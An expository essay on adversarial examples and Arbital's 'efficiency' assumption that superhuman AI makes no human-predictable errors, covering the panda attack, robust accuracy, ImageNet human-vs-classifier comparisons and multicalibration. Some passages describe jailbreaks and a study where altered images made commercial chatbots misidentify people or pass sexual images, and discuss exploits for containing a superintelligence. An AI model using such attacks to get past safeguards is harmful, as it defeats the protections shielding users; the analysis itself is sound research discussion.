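# Adversarial examples and the assumption that superhuman AI makes no mistakes humans can predict

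## Whether a superhuman average rules out predictable mistakes

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to cause a machine-learning model to err, though people have no difficulty with it. Such inputs bear on some writers' assumption that an AI far more capable than people would make no mistakes that people could predict. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

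The three researchers, all at Google, gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from the same year. The network labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They then added a faint pattern, calculated from the network itself, that shifted each pixel value in the direction that raised the network's error. The network labelled the pattern alone "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence, and the photograph with the pattern added "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

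The change moved no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's internal scale. Goodfellow and colleagues equate that amount with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, which records each colour of each pixel as one of 256 levels. Goodfellow later added in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change acts on the finer-grained numbers the network takes as input, and that it does not alter the 8-bit picture printed in the paper. A person sees the same panda in both images.

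GoogLeNet is long obsolete, but the weakness persists. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial chatbots described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

### Average case and worst case

GoogLeNet is a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial example", represents an image classifier as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m \to \{1,\dots,k\}$ that maps $m$ pixel values to one of $k$ labels. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in the panda experiment, usually has 1,000 labels, and a typical network for it takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $m$ is 150,528. The confidence figures are the shares the network assigns to the labels, which total 100%, and its answer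 is the label with the largest share.

Developers train such a classifier rather than writing its rules by hand. They adjust its internal numbers over a great many labelled examples until its answers mostly match the labels. They then measure its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right, on a test set of labelled examples kept out of the training. A benchmark is a test set that many groups use to compare results, and people can take the same test. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) says that classifiers have "reached or exceeded human performance" on ImageNet and similar benchmarks. This was still new at the time of the panda example. Goodfellow recalls that until shortly before then, nearly any input could fool an object-recognition model, and researchers were more surprised when one worked than when it failed.

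Benchmark accuracy describes the average case. It estimates how often the classifier is right on images that come from the same source as the test set, with nobody picking them to cause trouble. If $D$ stands for that source, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,].$$

The word "clean" signals that the images are unaltered. For the worst case, an opponent may add a change $\delta$ to each image, and the classifier gets credit only if no permitted change defeats it:

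$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\,].$$

$\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, here the most that any pixel value can change. Researchers can't try every perturbation $\delta$, so they run the strongest attack they have and report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could find errors that this one missed.

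The gap between clean and robust accuracy is large even for classifiers trained to resist attack. Bunzel (2026) collected 30 such classifiers for ImageNet in *VanillaBench*. Their mean clean accuracy was 73.12%, and their mean robust accuracy was 46.69% with a perturbation budget of 4/255, or about four steps on the 256-level scale. On average, then, attacks turned correct answers into errors on about a quarter of the test images. The best of the four such networks that Reznik and colleagues used fell from 79.7% to 62.3% accuracy with the same budget.

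Testing a network only with random distortions can make it look much more robust than it is against an opponent. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes about one sixteenth as large, which they had computed for that particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

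Chatbots show a similar gap between ordinary and chosen inputs. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to comply anyway. People have written many that work, often by hand. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a jailbreak subverts the model's policy, whereas the paper's altered images leave the policy intact and change only what the model takes the picture to show. More refusal training therefore doesn't defend against the images. In both cases an opponent selects the input, so average performance is a poor guide to how the model will respond.

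### The efficiency assumption

The assumption is that a sufficiently advanced AI, more capable than any that exists today, will make no mistakes that humans can systematically predict, and that humans will not be able to think of a strategy that serves the AI's goals better than the one it has chosen.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls an agent "efficient" relative to a group of people in a given domain if those people cannot predict which way it will err. An efficient agent may still be wrong about many things in that domain.

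The efficiency assumption is mainly used to reject forecasts that an AI will choose a plan a person can improve on. Suppose someone claims that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would follow plan X, and a listener can think of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips. Arbital recommends rejecting the forecast. Perhaps the AI will not follow X; if it does, then either Y has a flaw that the listener missed or X will turn out better than it looks. The assumption rules out the possibility that the AI fails to notice what a person noticed after five minutes' thought. The entry calls efficiency a "compact reply" to people who credit an AI with great cognitive power and then have it overlook a better option.

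Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, reason the same way in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the example of the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Much of the audience can see that better plans were available, and Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a dangerously capable AI would see this too. They report that GPT-4o, a 2024 chatbot, readily listed more effective methods when asked. They apply this argument to people who hope to outsmart a superintelligence with a trick that even a human adversary would anticipate.

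The assumption thus affects which safety plans people take seriously. If it holds, any plan that relies on the AI making a foreseeable mistake will not work. If it fails, some superhuman systems may have exploits, which are repeatable ways for people with less general skill to make them err. Those exploits could help people contain such a system or help an attacker misuse it.

It is less clear how much the case for concern about AI depends on efficiency. A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it, since a system could be dangerous or valuable long before it was better than people in every way. The respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. This seems right, because an AI that outwitted people in most respects could do great harm despite a few blind spots, so refuting the efficiency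 assumption would not show that such an AI was safe.

### Three claims in one objection

People can make classifiers err on demand, even though the classifiers match or beat people on a benchmark. These failures look like a counterexample to the expectation that future agents more capable than any human will make no errors people can predict. How far they count against it depends on a point of logic, a finding about present systems and a forecast. The objection treats these as one claim, but each needs its own support.

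High average performance does not rule out predictable mistakes, because an average over many inputs barely reflects what happens on rare ones. A classifier could be right on all but one of a million images, and anyone who knew the exception could predict its error every time. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They drew points from two spheres in a high-dimensional space, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained a network on a million of these points to tell which sphere a point came from. The network then made no errors in 10 million samples. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length, which passed inside the inner sphere in some directions and outside the outer one in others. The network therefore misclassifies some points on both spheres, although a person would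 soon notice that every point is exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. Ten million correct answers in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in 10 million.

Arbital acknowledges that chess programs far stronger than any human player could still make moves that looked like mistakes and were mistakes. It argues that "enough raw cognitive power" would make an AI efficient, but a high score on a test set is at best weak evidence of such power.

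There is recent and fairly direct evidence that present systems make mistakes humans can predict. Zhang and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, altered images to fool publicly available vision models, then submitted them to commercial systems whose workings they could not inspect, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They used a basic technique that other researchers had proposed in 2016. In hundreds of attempts to make a system mistake one person for another or to get sexual images past it, the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The attackers also chose in advance which mistake the system would make, which goes beyond predicting that it would be wrong.

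Goodfellow accepts that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally, but points out that they do occur wherever there is an adversary, such as a spammer facing a spam filter. This is one answer to the objection that doctored images lie outside the domain in which anyone claimed good performance. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives another, which applies even if nobody attacks the system. Developers may believe that they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned an oddly shaped set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same worry in 2014, when they compared the successes of such classifiers to a "Potemkin village".

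A more serious reservation is that nobody can tell just by looking at the panda image that the classifier will label it a gibbon. The researchers used a computer and a network to calculate from. Whether their success shows that *people* can predict the error depends on whether the observer, the party relative to whom one claims efficiency, may use those tools.

The forecast that future superhuman agents will not be efficient either is the hardest of the three to support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all current networks, to keep producing "weird squiggles" in what the networks learn. These are special inputs that resemble the training data but break the labelling the developers intended. He doubted that anyone would have a competitive method without them by the time people were trying to build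 general AI. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, guessed that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, would probably work given a large enough model and enough data. The essay cautiously favours Christiano's view, but one of its commenters thought that such training fixes only the symptoms.

Yudkowsky's belief in squiggles is consistent with his defense of the efficiency assumption, because the squiggles he had in mind were ones "findable by powerful intelligence". A system can be efficient relative to humans and still contain errors that only a stronger mind could find. Anyone who cites fooled classifiers as evidence against the efficiency of future agents therefore has to show that flaws of this kind will survive in those agents, and that people, with the tools they have by then, will be able to find them before the agents do.

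## Efficiency relative to human observers

Arbital defines an agent as efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The observer can be one person, a group or all of humanity. Almost every word of the definition narrows it, so whether a fooled classifier counts against the efficiency assumption depends on how one reads those words.

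Epistemic efficiency concerns the agent's estimates. It holds if the observer cannot predict the direction in which those estimates will be wrong. Suppose the agent estimates a quantity $X$ as $A$, and the observer may adjust each estimate by an amount $b$, using a rule that relies only on what the observer knows beforehand. The agent is epistemically efficient if no such rule brings its estimates closer to the truth on average:

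$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-A-b)^2\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[(X-A)^2\big]\quad\text{for every rule } b \text{ the observer could apply.}$$

An agent fails the efficiency test if a rule reliably improves even a rare few of its estimates while leaving the rest unchanged, however accurate the agent is overall.

Instrumental efficiency concerns the agent's choices. Let $U$, the agent's utility, be a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome. Its strategy $\pi$ must then do at least as well by that measure as any strategy $\pi'$ that the observer can think of within the same domain:

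$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U\mid\pi'].$$

Arbital's wording could mean either the utility the agent actually gets or its expected utility, the average over possible outcomes. Expected utility is the more workable reading, because a person who bets on a long shot will sometimes win and do better than an agent that judged the odds correctly.

Arbital uses "efficient" without qualification only for an agent that meets both conditions in every domain, relative to all of humanity. According to Arbital, such an agent would almost surely be superintelligent.

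### What each qualifier excludes

A navigation program picks the quickest route across a city and estimates how long the drive will take. A visitor cannot improve on the route or the estimate, but a local taxi driver knows that the estimates run ten minutes short whenever there is a match at the football ground. The program is therefore efficient relative to the visitor but not to the taxi driver. If the definition did not name an observer, an efficient program could make no error that anyone could predict, even someone who had tomorrow's traffic records. Hardly any agent with limited information could meet that standard.

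The domain determines which estimates and strategies count. The taxi driver may also know that the train is faster than any road, but this does not make the program bad at choosing roads. Changing the domain can also change what the agent can do. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) notes that even a superintelligence could not win the abstract game of tic-tac-toe against a person who plays correctly, but in a real game it might sabotage the other player if it had a strong incentive to win. Anyone who claims that an image classifier is efficient likewise has to say whether the domain includes pictures that an opponent has altered.

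Suppose the program sends the visitor on a long detour because a flood has closed the bridge on the direct road. The visitor does not know about the flood and takes the detour for a mistake. Arbital does not define a "real" error, but its chess examples suggest that the word "real" excludes choices that only look wrong to the observer. Without that word, the program would seem worse as its knowledge outgrew the visitor's. But defenders of efficiency can also easily use the word to dismiss an apparent mistake, so critics may object that nothing could refute the assumption.

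A program is inefficient relative to human observers if they can predict its errors systematically and in advance. If enough visitors guess that today's drive will take twelve minutes longer than the program estimates, some of them will be right, but the guess is not systematic because it would make the estimate worse on most other days. A visitor who notices the delay during the drive has not predicted it in advance, and if that counted, every error that someone noticed would make the program inefficient. Zhang and colleagues, who submitted altered pictures to commercial vision models, met both conditions much better than a lucky guesser does. They chose the mistake beforehand and had a repeatable method, although it did not always succeed.

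Instrumental efficiency is judged by the agent's own preferences. A passenger who wants to see the coast may dislike a route-planning program's choice of the motorway, but the program's goal is speed and the motorway is faster. If the passenger's taste set the standard, any agent with unusual goals would look incompetent. An AI that cared only about paperclips would not be making a mistake by its own standard if it turned a city into paperclips.

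Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares an efficient agent to a machine that checks how many paperclips would follow from each possible output, then produces the output that leads to the most. People who picture the agent as a mind may hope to persuade it that trading with humans would bring in more paperclips than turning them into paperclips, but if they picture the machine, they have to work out which option really yields more. The metaphor exaggerates what an efficient agent could do, since the machine could also immediately produce the key to any encrypted message.

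A classifier has no obvious preferences of this kind, so adversarial images are more directly relevant to epistemic efficiency. For this purpose, we treat the classifier's label as its estimate of what the picture shows.

### Stars and share prices

Arbital claims that people should not expect to know, for example, that a superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star will be 10% too high, even though the estimate may be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, someone might predict that the superintelligence will underestimate the number in the Sun because hydrogen atoms are light, but it would already have allowed for that. Any reasoning that lets people foresee an error would also let the superintelligence correct it.

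This holds only if the agent can learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people or their institutions use, a requirement that Arbital notes is implicit. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that people could consider and the agent could not, people would predict better than the agent in those cases.

Arbital's main everyday comparison is the efficient-markets hypothesis, applied to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares. On this view, nobody can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The prices can be wrong, and they sometimes correct sharply, but people cannot repeatedly predict the corrections. According to Arbital, steady profits from selling options, contracts in which the seller collects a fee and takes on the risk of a large price move, are equally suspect. The seller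 has probably not found an error in the market, and a rare loss will eventually wipe out the gains.

One commenter on the entry reports feeling this in a game with a betting market. The market might well have been wrong, and a bet might have made money, but the commenter was sure that betting at all would lose money on average.

The comparison with markets applies only to short periods, very active markets and public information. Yudkowsky's version, which concerns a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead, explicitly excludes private information. The comparison also applies only to estimates, because a market price does not choose between plans. In Arbital's example, nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a well-traded market and get back a design for a thorium-fuelled nuclear plant so good that an engineer's claim to have a better one must be wrong.

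### Corporations and chess programs

The paperclip argument is a reason to reject a forecast that an AI will follow strategy X when a listener can think of a better strategy Y. The AI won't necessarily choose Y either, because there may be an even better strategy that no human has thought of.

Corporations are not efficient relative to human observers, so their critics may be right. Arbital takes future cash flow as a plausible measure of a corporation's goal, and observes that outsiders often have good grounds to say that a corporation could do 10% better by that measure. A company's share price commonly rises just after it fires its chief executive or corrects some other mistake that investors had recognised for years.

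A trader who foresees an error in a company's share price can profit by trading on it, which pushes the price towards the right level. But an investor who foresees an error in the company's strategy usually has no such way to correct it, so the error persists. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that very few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, and suggests that the results might embarrass overconfident managers.

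Corporations also show that a large advantage over individuals in one task does not guarantee an advantage in another. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on the parts at once. Strategy is harder to divide among people. According to a guess on Arbital, a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 would have played little better than its strongest employee. Arbital also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a large team called "The World".

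Chess programs come closer to instrumental efficiency, at least relative to most people. A program from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who might also notice that it moved its queen more often than it needed to. An ordinary player couldn't find such a habit in a program from 2015. If that program makes a surprising move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks, or that the move they expected is worse. Arbital limits this claim to people who are not grandmasters with hours to think. The time-machine entry adds the condition "without machine assistance", because a person with a stronger program could find real errors in the one from 2015.

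Arbital's entries differ slightly on how good chess programs are relative to experts. The entry on efficiency says that even modern chess programs are not so advanced that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* places computer chess at about the efficient level in 2016, on the grounds that teams of humans and programs were beginning to lose to programs alone. The evidence for this is thin, as the entry includes a request for a citation. Chess programs have also become stronger since then.

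The two judgements are closer than they look. A grandmaster might sometimes spot a mistake by the program but raise so many false alarms that following the advice would make the program play worse. The grandmaster would then have identified some of the program's errors correctly without being able to predict them systematically. If the grandmaster could recognise a type of position in which these objections were usually right, the program would no longer be efficient relative to that grandmaster.

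Arbital says that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. Perfect players exist for tic-tac-toe, but everyday software falls well short of that standard. One commenter estimated that when Google Maps gives a direction that seems stupid, there is about a 40% chance that it really is. The efficiency assumption therefore describes an agent that nobody has yet observed in the world at large, so the case for expecting one has to rest on argument.

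### The bias-correction argument

A commenter on the Arbital entry sets out such an argument as a short proof with two premises. The first is that an AI would correct any bias it knew it had. The second is that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

The last line of the proof as posted says that a superintelligence cannot be efficient at any task, which is the opposite of what the commenter set out to show. A valid version runs as follows:

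1. Suppose that, on some task, people can systematically predict an error in the superintelligence's final answers.
2. Since it predicts its own errors better than people do, it can predict this one too.
3. Since it corrects any bias that it knows of, it has already corrected this one.
4. The error is then absent from its final answers, which contradicts the supposition. There is no such task, so the superintelligence is efficient at all of them.

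If people could tell that a superintelligence's estimates of the number of atoms in a star were consistently 10% too high, for instance, the superintelligence could tell too, and would divide its estimate by 1.1 before giving it.

Line 2 does not follow from the premise about self-prediction, because an agent can be better than people at predicting its own errors overall and still miss some that they catch. Suppose it foresees 99 of the 100 kinds of error it is prone to, and people foresee only ten. If those ten include the one it misses, people can predict that error every time it comes up. The proof therefore needs the stronger premise that the agent foresees *every* error of its own that people can foresee. A high average does not establish this, just as a high benchmark score does not establish that a classifier has no predictable mistakes.

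Adversarial examples challenge this premise because the attacker looks for inputs on which the system errs without detecting a problem. GoogLeNet's confidence score was the closest thing it had to a prediction of its own error, and after the attack on the panda photograph, that score was far higher for the wrong answer than it had been for the right one.

Arbital's definition of efficiency makes no exception for private information. Yudkowsky's comparison with share prices does, so a defender of efficiency could argue with some force that the attacker is like a trader with inside knowledge, since only the attacker knows what went into the picture. But the fact that the network gets wrong is hardly private, because anyone who looks at the picture can see a panda.

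Other systems don't satisfy the premise about correction. A corporation may keep following a strategy for years while people inside and outside it know the strategy is mistaken. GoogLeNet doesn't satisfy the premise either, because it labels an image in a single pass and has no step in which it could reconsider. A more elaborate system might have such a step, so this second failure is weaker evidence about future agents than the failure of self-prediction is.

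The words "by definition" also limit what the proof can establish. If a superintelligence must, by definition, be able to foresee every error that people can foresee, then its estimates are efficient, provided that it corrects the biases it finds. Whether developers will build a system with that ability remains an open question. Some definitions are weaker. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises a framework in which a superintelligence has to exceed human intelligence in "practically all domains". A system could meet that definition and still be worse than people at recognising some of its own mistakes.

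The proof covers estimates, but extending it to strategies requires another premise. An agent might evaluate every plan it considers without bias and still never consider the best one. According to Arbital, instrumental efficiency therefore requires that the agent can conceive of any useful strategy that humans can.

### How much depends on the assumption

The commenter who objected that few arguments about superintelligence need efficiency was thinking mainly of epistemic efficiency. An AI that is efficient relative to people is roughly one that is smarter than them in every way, whereas most discussion concerns systems that are smarter in some ways. The commenter saw no sudden change in the safety problem or the economic value of AI when it becomes smarter than people in every way. Reaching that point mainly affects how hard it is for humans to do anything useful.

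The same commenter thought that the assumption makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume, as a first step, that an AI would be efficient relative to an average college graduate. A comment on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* helps explain why the assumption makes the problem easier. According to that comment, discussions of AI safety often describe problems as hard because the agent is not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. An AI that misjudges what people want can do damage that an AI with better judgement would know how to avoid.

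The respondent who conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs still defended the concept, noting that it has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs and that it separates superintelligences from corporations, which some people describe as equally worrying. *Advanced agent properties* is consistent with the concession, since it calls efficiency relative to human civilisation sufficient but not necessary for an AI to think of any tactic a human can.

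The respondent also claims that an AI that is not efficient in any domain does not matter, because it could not even play chess at a superhuman level. This is too strong if the observers include experts. By Arbital's own account, an AI could play far better than any human and still have strange weak spots that sometimes lead it to make moves masters can see are wrong. Amateurs have since beaten strong Go programs by exploiting such weak spots. The claim is more plausible if the observer is an ordinary player.

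Many of the arguments that rely on efficiency need only a weaker assumption. Arbital calls an AI "high-human" if it performs as well as exceptionally competent humans, and expects such an AI to see most of the strategies a person would see. The paperclip argument usually requires only this, since the AI just has to notice the particular strategy Y that the listener thought of. The film example that Yudkowsky and Soares use requires even less, since they report that GPT-4o could list better plans than the fictional AI's.

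An argument has to assume full efficiency if its conclusion covers every strategy or input that people might find. One such conclusion is that no human trick could ever outwit a superintelligence. A single reliable exploit would refute that conclusion, but it would hardly weaken the expectation that a capable AI will notice an obviously better plan.

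## Superhuman accuracy and why it is weaker than efficiency

The claim that image classifiers surpass people on ImageNet goes back to one person's score. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared two trained annotators with GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example, on the same test. It used top-5 error, the measure that ranked entries in the annual ImageNet competition. A contestant may give five labels for each image, and the answer is an error only if none of them matches the official label.

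The test is hard for people because ImageNet has 1,000 labels, over 100 of them for breeds of dog. The two annotators chose from a list of all the labels, with 13 sample photographs beside each, and took about a minute per image. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with an error rate of 5.1%, lower than GoogLeNet's 6.8% on the same images. The other practised on only 100 images and then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%, higher than GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right label was on the list.

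The annotators also made different mistakes. Both labelled 204 of the images, and at least one of them found the right label for all but five. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore estimated an error of 2.4% for an "optimistic" human, who is right whenever either annotator is. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 4.9%. The human figure is generous, since nobody had to decide which annotator to believe. It still matters because the observer in the definition of efficiency can be a group.

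He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, then reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, 0.16 percentage points below the human score of 5.1%. They believed this was the first result to surpass human performance on the dataset. It came from combining six networks, and their best single network had an error of 5.71%, worse than the human score. The human score came from one annotator and 1,500 images, so the random choice of images could have moved it by about a percentage point either way. He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, because machines still made obvious errors on images that people find easy.

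Allowing five guesses per image also makes some distinctions unnecessary. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020) points out that ImageNet has five labels for turtles, so a contestant can list all five for any turtle.

### What relabelling found

Researchers now mostly report top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess. This measure has the opposite fault of marking some correct answers wrong. Each ImageNet image has one official label, but many images show several things with their own labels, and a contestant who names one of the others loses the point.

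Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 images that researchers usually use to test classifiers. They had 19 classifiers propose labels, asked five people to judge the proposals wherever a selection of the classifiers disagreed with the official label, and accepted any label that passed. By this standard, the official labels were right on 90.0% of the images and the two best networks on 90.5%, so the networks matched the new human judgements slightly better than the labels they had been trained to reproduce did. The networks' error was about 9% when measured against the new labels and about 11% against the official ones.

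Beyer and colleagues also found that part of the classifiers' success came from learning how ImageNet's makers chose labels, a skill that is of no use outside the test. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, each of which is a possible label. Someone who recognised everything in the picture but had to guess which item the official label named would be right on 29.9% of the images labelled "desktop computer", while two of the strongest networks were right on 71.1%.

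Shankar and colleagues compared people and classifiers again, allowing one guess and accepting any valid label. They first reviewed the predictions of 72 networks on about 40,000 images to decide which labels were valid. Five of the researchers then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 images, half of them from the original ImageNet. On the original ImageNet images, the five scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. Three of the five had seen the images during the review, though not in the preceding six months. The two who had never seen them both did better than the best network. All five scored 3 to 9 points higher than the classifiers of early 2015, so the first claim of superhuman accuracy looks premature.

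By 2022 the best classifiers had overtaken these labellers. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network, ViT-3B, had made on 20,000 images. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the official label. The other 378 were real mistakes, and about 40% of those were "major", meaning that a person who understood the labels would find them obviously wrong. In one of them, the network labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". A more accurate network, Greedy Soups, made 249 real mistakes, 36% of them major.

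Vasudevan and colleagues then used their corrected labels to compare both networks with the best labeller from the 2020 study, on the 1,000 original ImageNet images that the labeller had seen:

| | All images | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The word "superhuman" is defensible for the test as a whole, but the margin is only 4 to 12 images in 1,000. The networks are ahead because they can identify species and breeds that few people know. Russakovsky and colleagues expected expert annotators to make far fewer errors on these categories. On ordinary objects, the best labeller was still slightly ahead of the networks.

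*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough relabelling so far. They judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong, compared with Russakovsky and colleagues' estimate of 0.3%, and found more than one valid label for a third of the images. EVA-02, the strongest classifier they tested, scored 91.3% on the official labels and 91.4% on the new ones. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published earlier that year, relabelled 625 of the 1,000 categories and reported about 90% for EVA-02 on both sets of labels. Top-1 accuracy has therefore barely moved since 2022, when Vasudevan and colleagues listed a network at 91.0%. (Their figures of around 98% are not comparable with these, because the two groups approved different labels.) General-purpose chatbots do worse than specialised classifiers.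 GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% on the official labels and 77.6% on the new ones.

### Predictable errors without an attacker

Suppose a classifier and a human observer both label 10,000 images. The classifier mislabels 300 (3%) and the observer mislabels 500 (5%). But all 300 of the classifier's errors are among 400 images with a feature the observer can see, such as a photo filter. The observer predicts an error whenever the feature is present and no error otherwise.

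These predictions are right on 300 of the 400 images with the feature, and they include every error the classifier makes. The observer is less accurate than the classifier but can still systematically predict where it will go wrong. The classifier is therefore superhuman by the usual measure but not efficient relative to this observer, even though nobody altered or chose images to make it fail.

The observer can often correct the errors too. If the observer's usual 5% error rate holds on the 400 images, using the observer's labels for those images and the classifier's for the rest leaves 20 errors instead of 300. But the observer might be worse than the classifier on images with the feature, and then the prediction would serve only as a warning.

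An efficient classifier is at least as accurate as the observer. If the observer were more accurate over the whole test, replacing every one of the classifier's answers with the observer's would improve them, and the classifier would not be efficient. Superhuman accuracy shows that this rule fails, but narrower rules could still improve the answers.

Real classifiers make some errors of this kind. GoogLeNet was wrong on about 100 of the 1,500 images in the 2014 study, and the more practised annotator was right on about 70 of those. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 22 of the network's errors to very small or thin objects, 13 to photo filters, and 6 to drawings, toys, statues and similar depictions. They attributed none of the annotator's errors to these causes. These counts do not measure how reliably someone could have predicted an error, because they leave out the filtered photographs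 and small objects that GoogLeNet labelled correctly.

Error rates for particular kinds of image are more informative. The combined networks of He and colleagues had a top-5 error of 4.94% overall but 49% on images of letter openers, and made no errors in 113 categories. Anyone who saw a letter opener in a picture could have predicted that the system had a roughly even chance of failing. Volkov and colleagues measured a weaker effect for toys, drawings and other stylised depictions. On images with a single valid label, the accuracy of EVA-02 fell from 91.5% overall to 87.3% on such depictions, and that of an older classifier, EffNetV2, fell from 88.8% to 79.0%. Even with EffNetV2, someone who predicted an error on every such image would be wrong about four times in five.

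There is also evidence that errors become harder to predict as classifiers improve. Vasudevan and colleagues looked for pairs of labels that ViT-3B regularly confused and found no consistent pattern. Most pairs came up once or twice, and the most common only five times each. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), Peychev, Müller and colleagues used a program to sort the errors of 962 classifiers. More accurate classifiers had a smaller share of errors that were severe, meaning that none of the paper's milder explanations applied.

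Both findings count against the objection that accurate classifiers have large, obvious weak spots, but they cover only the patterns these researchers looked for. Vasudevan and colleagues found another kind of pattern when they compared major mistakes with the training images. ViT-3B mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. A person who knew the training images well might have predicted that mistake.

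### Being right on average within every group

A classifier whose accuracy varies from one kind of image to another can still be epistemically efficient if it reports lower confidence on the kinds it classifies less accurately. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on certain days is not making a predictable error if it rains on half of them.

Suppose the classifier in the 10,000-image example attaches a confidence of 97% to every label. It is right on 97% of the images, so its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. But the observer knows the classifier is right on only 25% of the images with the feature and on all of the others. If the observer changes the confidence to 25% for images with the feature and 100% for the rest, the mean squared error falls from 0.0291 to 0.0075 (counting a correct label as 1 and an incorrect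 one as 0). The classifier therefore fails the test of epistemic efficiency even though it is accurate and calibrated.

The mathematical property closest to epistemic efficiency is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Multicalibration* (2018). They wanted predictions about people, such as medical risks, to be right for minorities as well as for the population as a whole. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a predictor gives for input $x$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a collection of groups, each defined by a test that an input passes or fails. Apart from an allowance for a small fraction of each group, the predictor is multicalibrated if

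$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,y-p(x)\,\big|\,x\in S,\;p(x)=v\,\big]\Big|\;\le\;\alpha\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every value } v.$$

Within each group, the event must happen for a fraction $v$ of the inputs that received the prediction $v$, to within a tolerance $\alpha$. Ordinary calibration requires this only for the group that contains every input.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to build such a predictor:

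1. Start with any predictions.
2. Search for a group and a value at which the average prediction is wrong by more than $\alpha$.
3. Shift the predictions there by the amount of the error.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

Each shift lowers the mean squared error, so the procedure has to stop. In the 10,000-image example, the test "has the feature" would reveal a 72-point gap, and the procedure would lower the confidence on those images from 97% to 25%. The search is the hard part because a rich collection can contain far too many groups to check one at a time.

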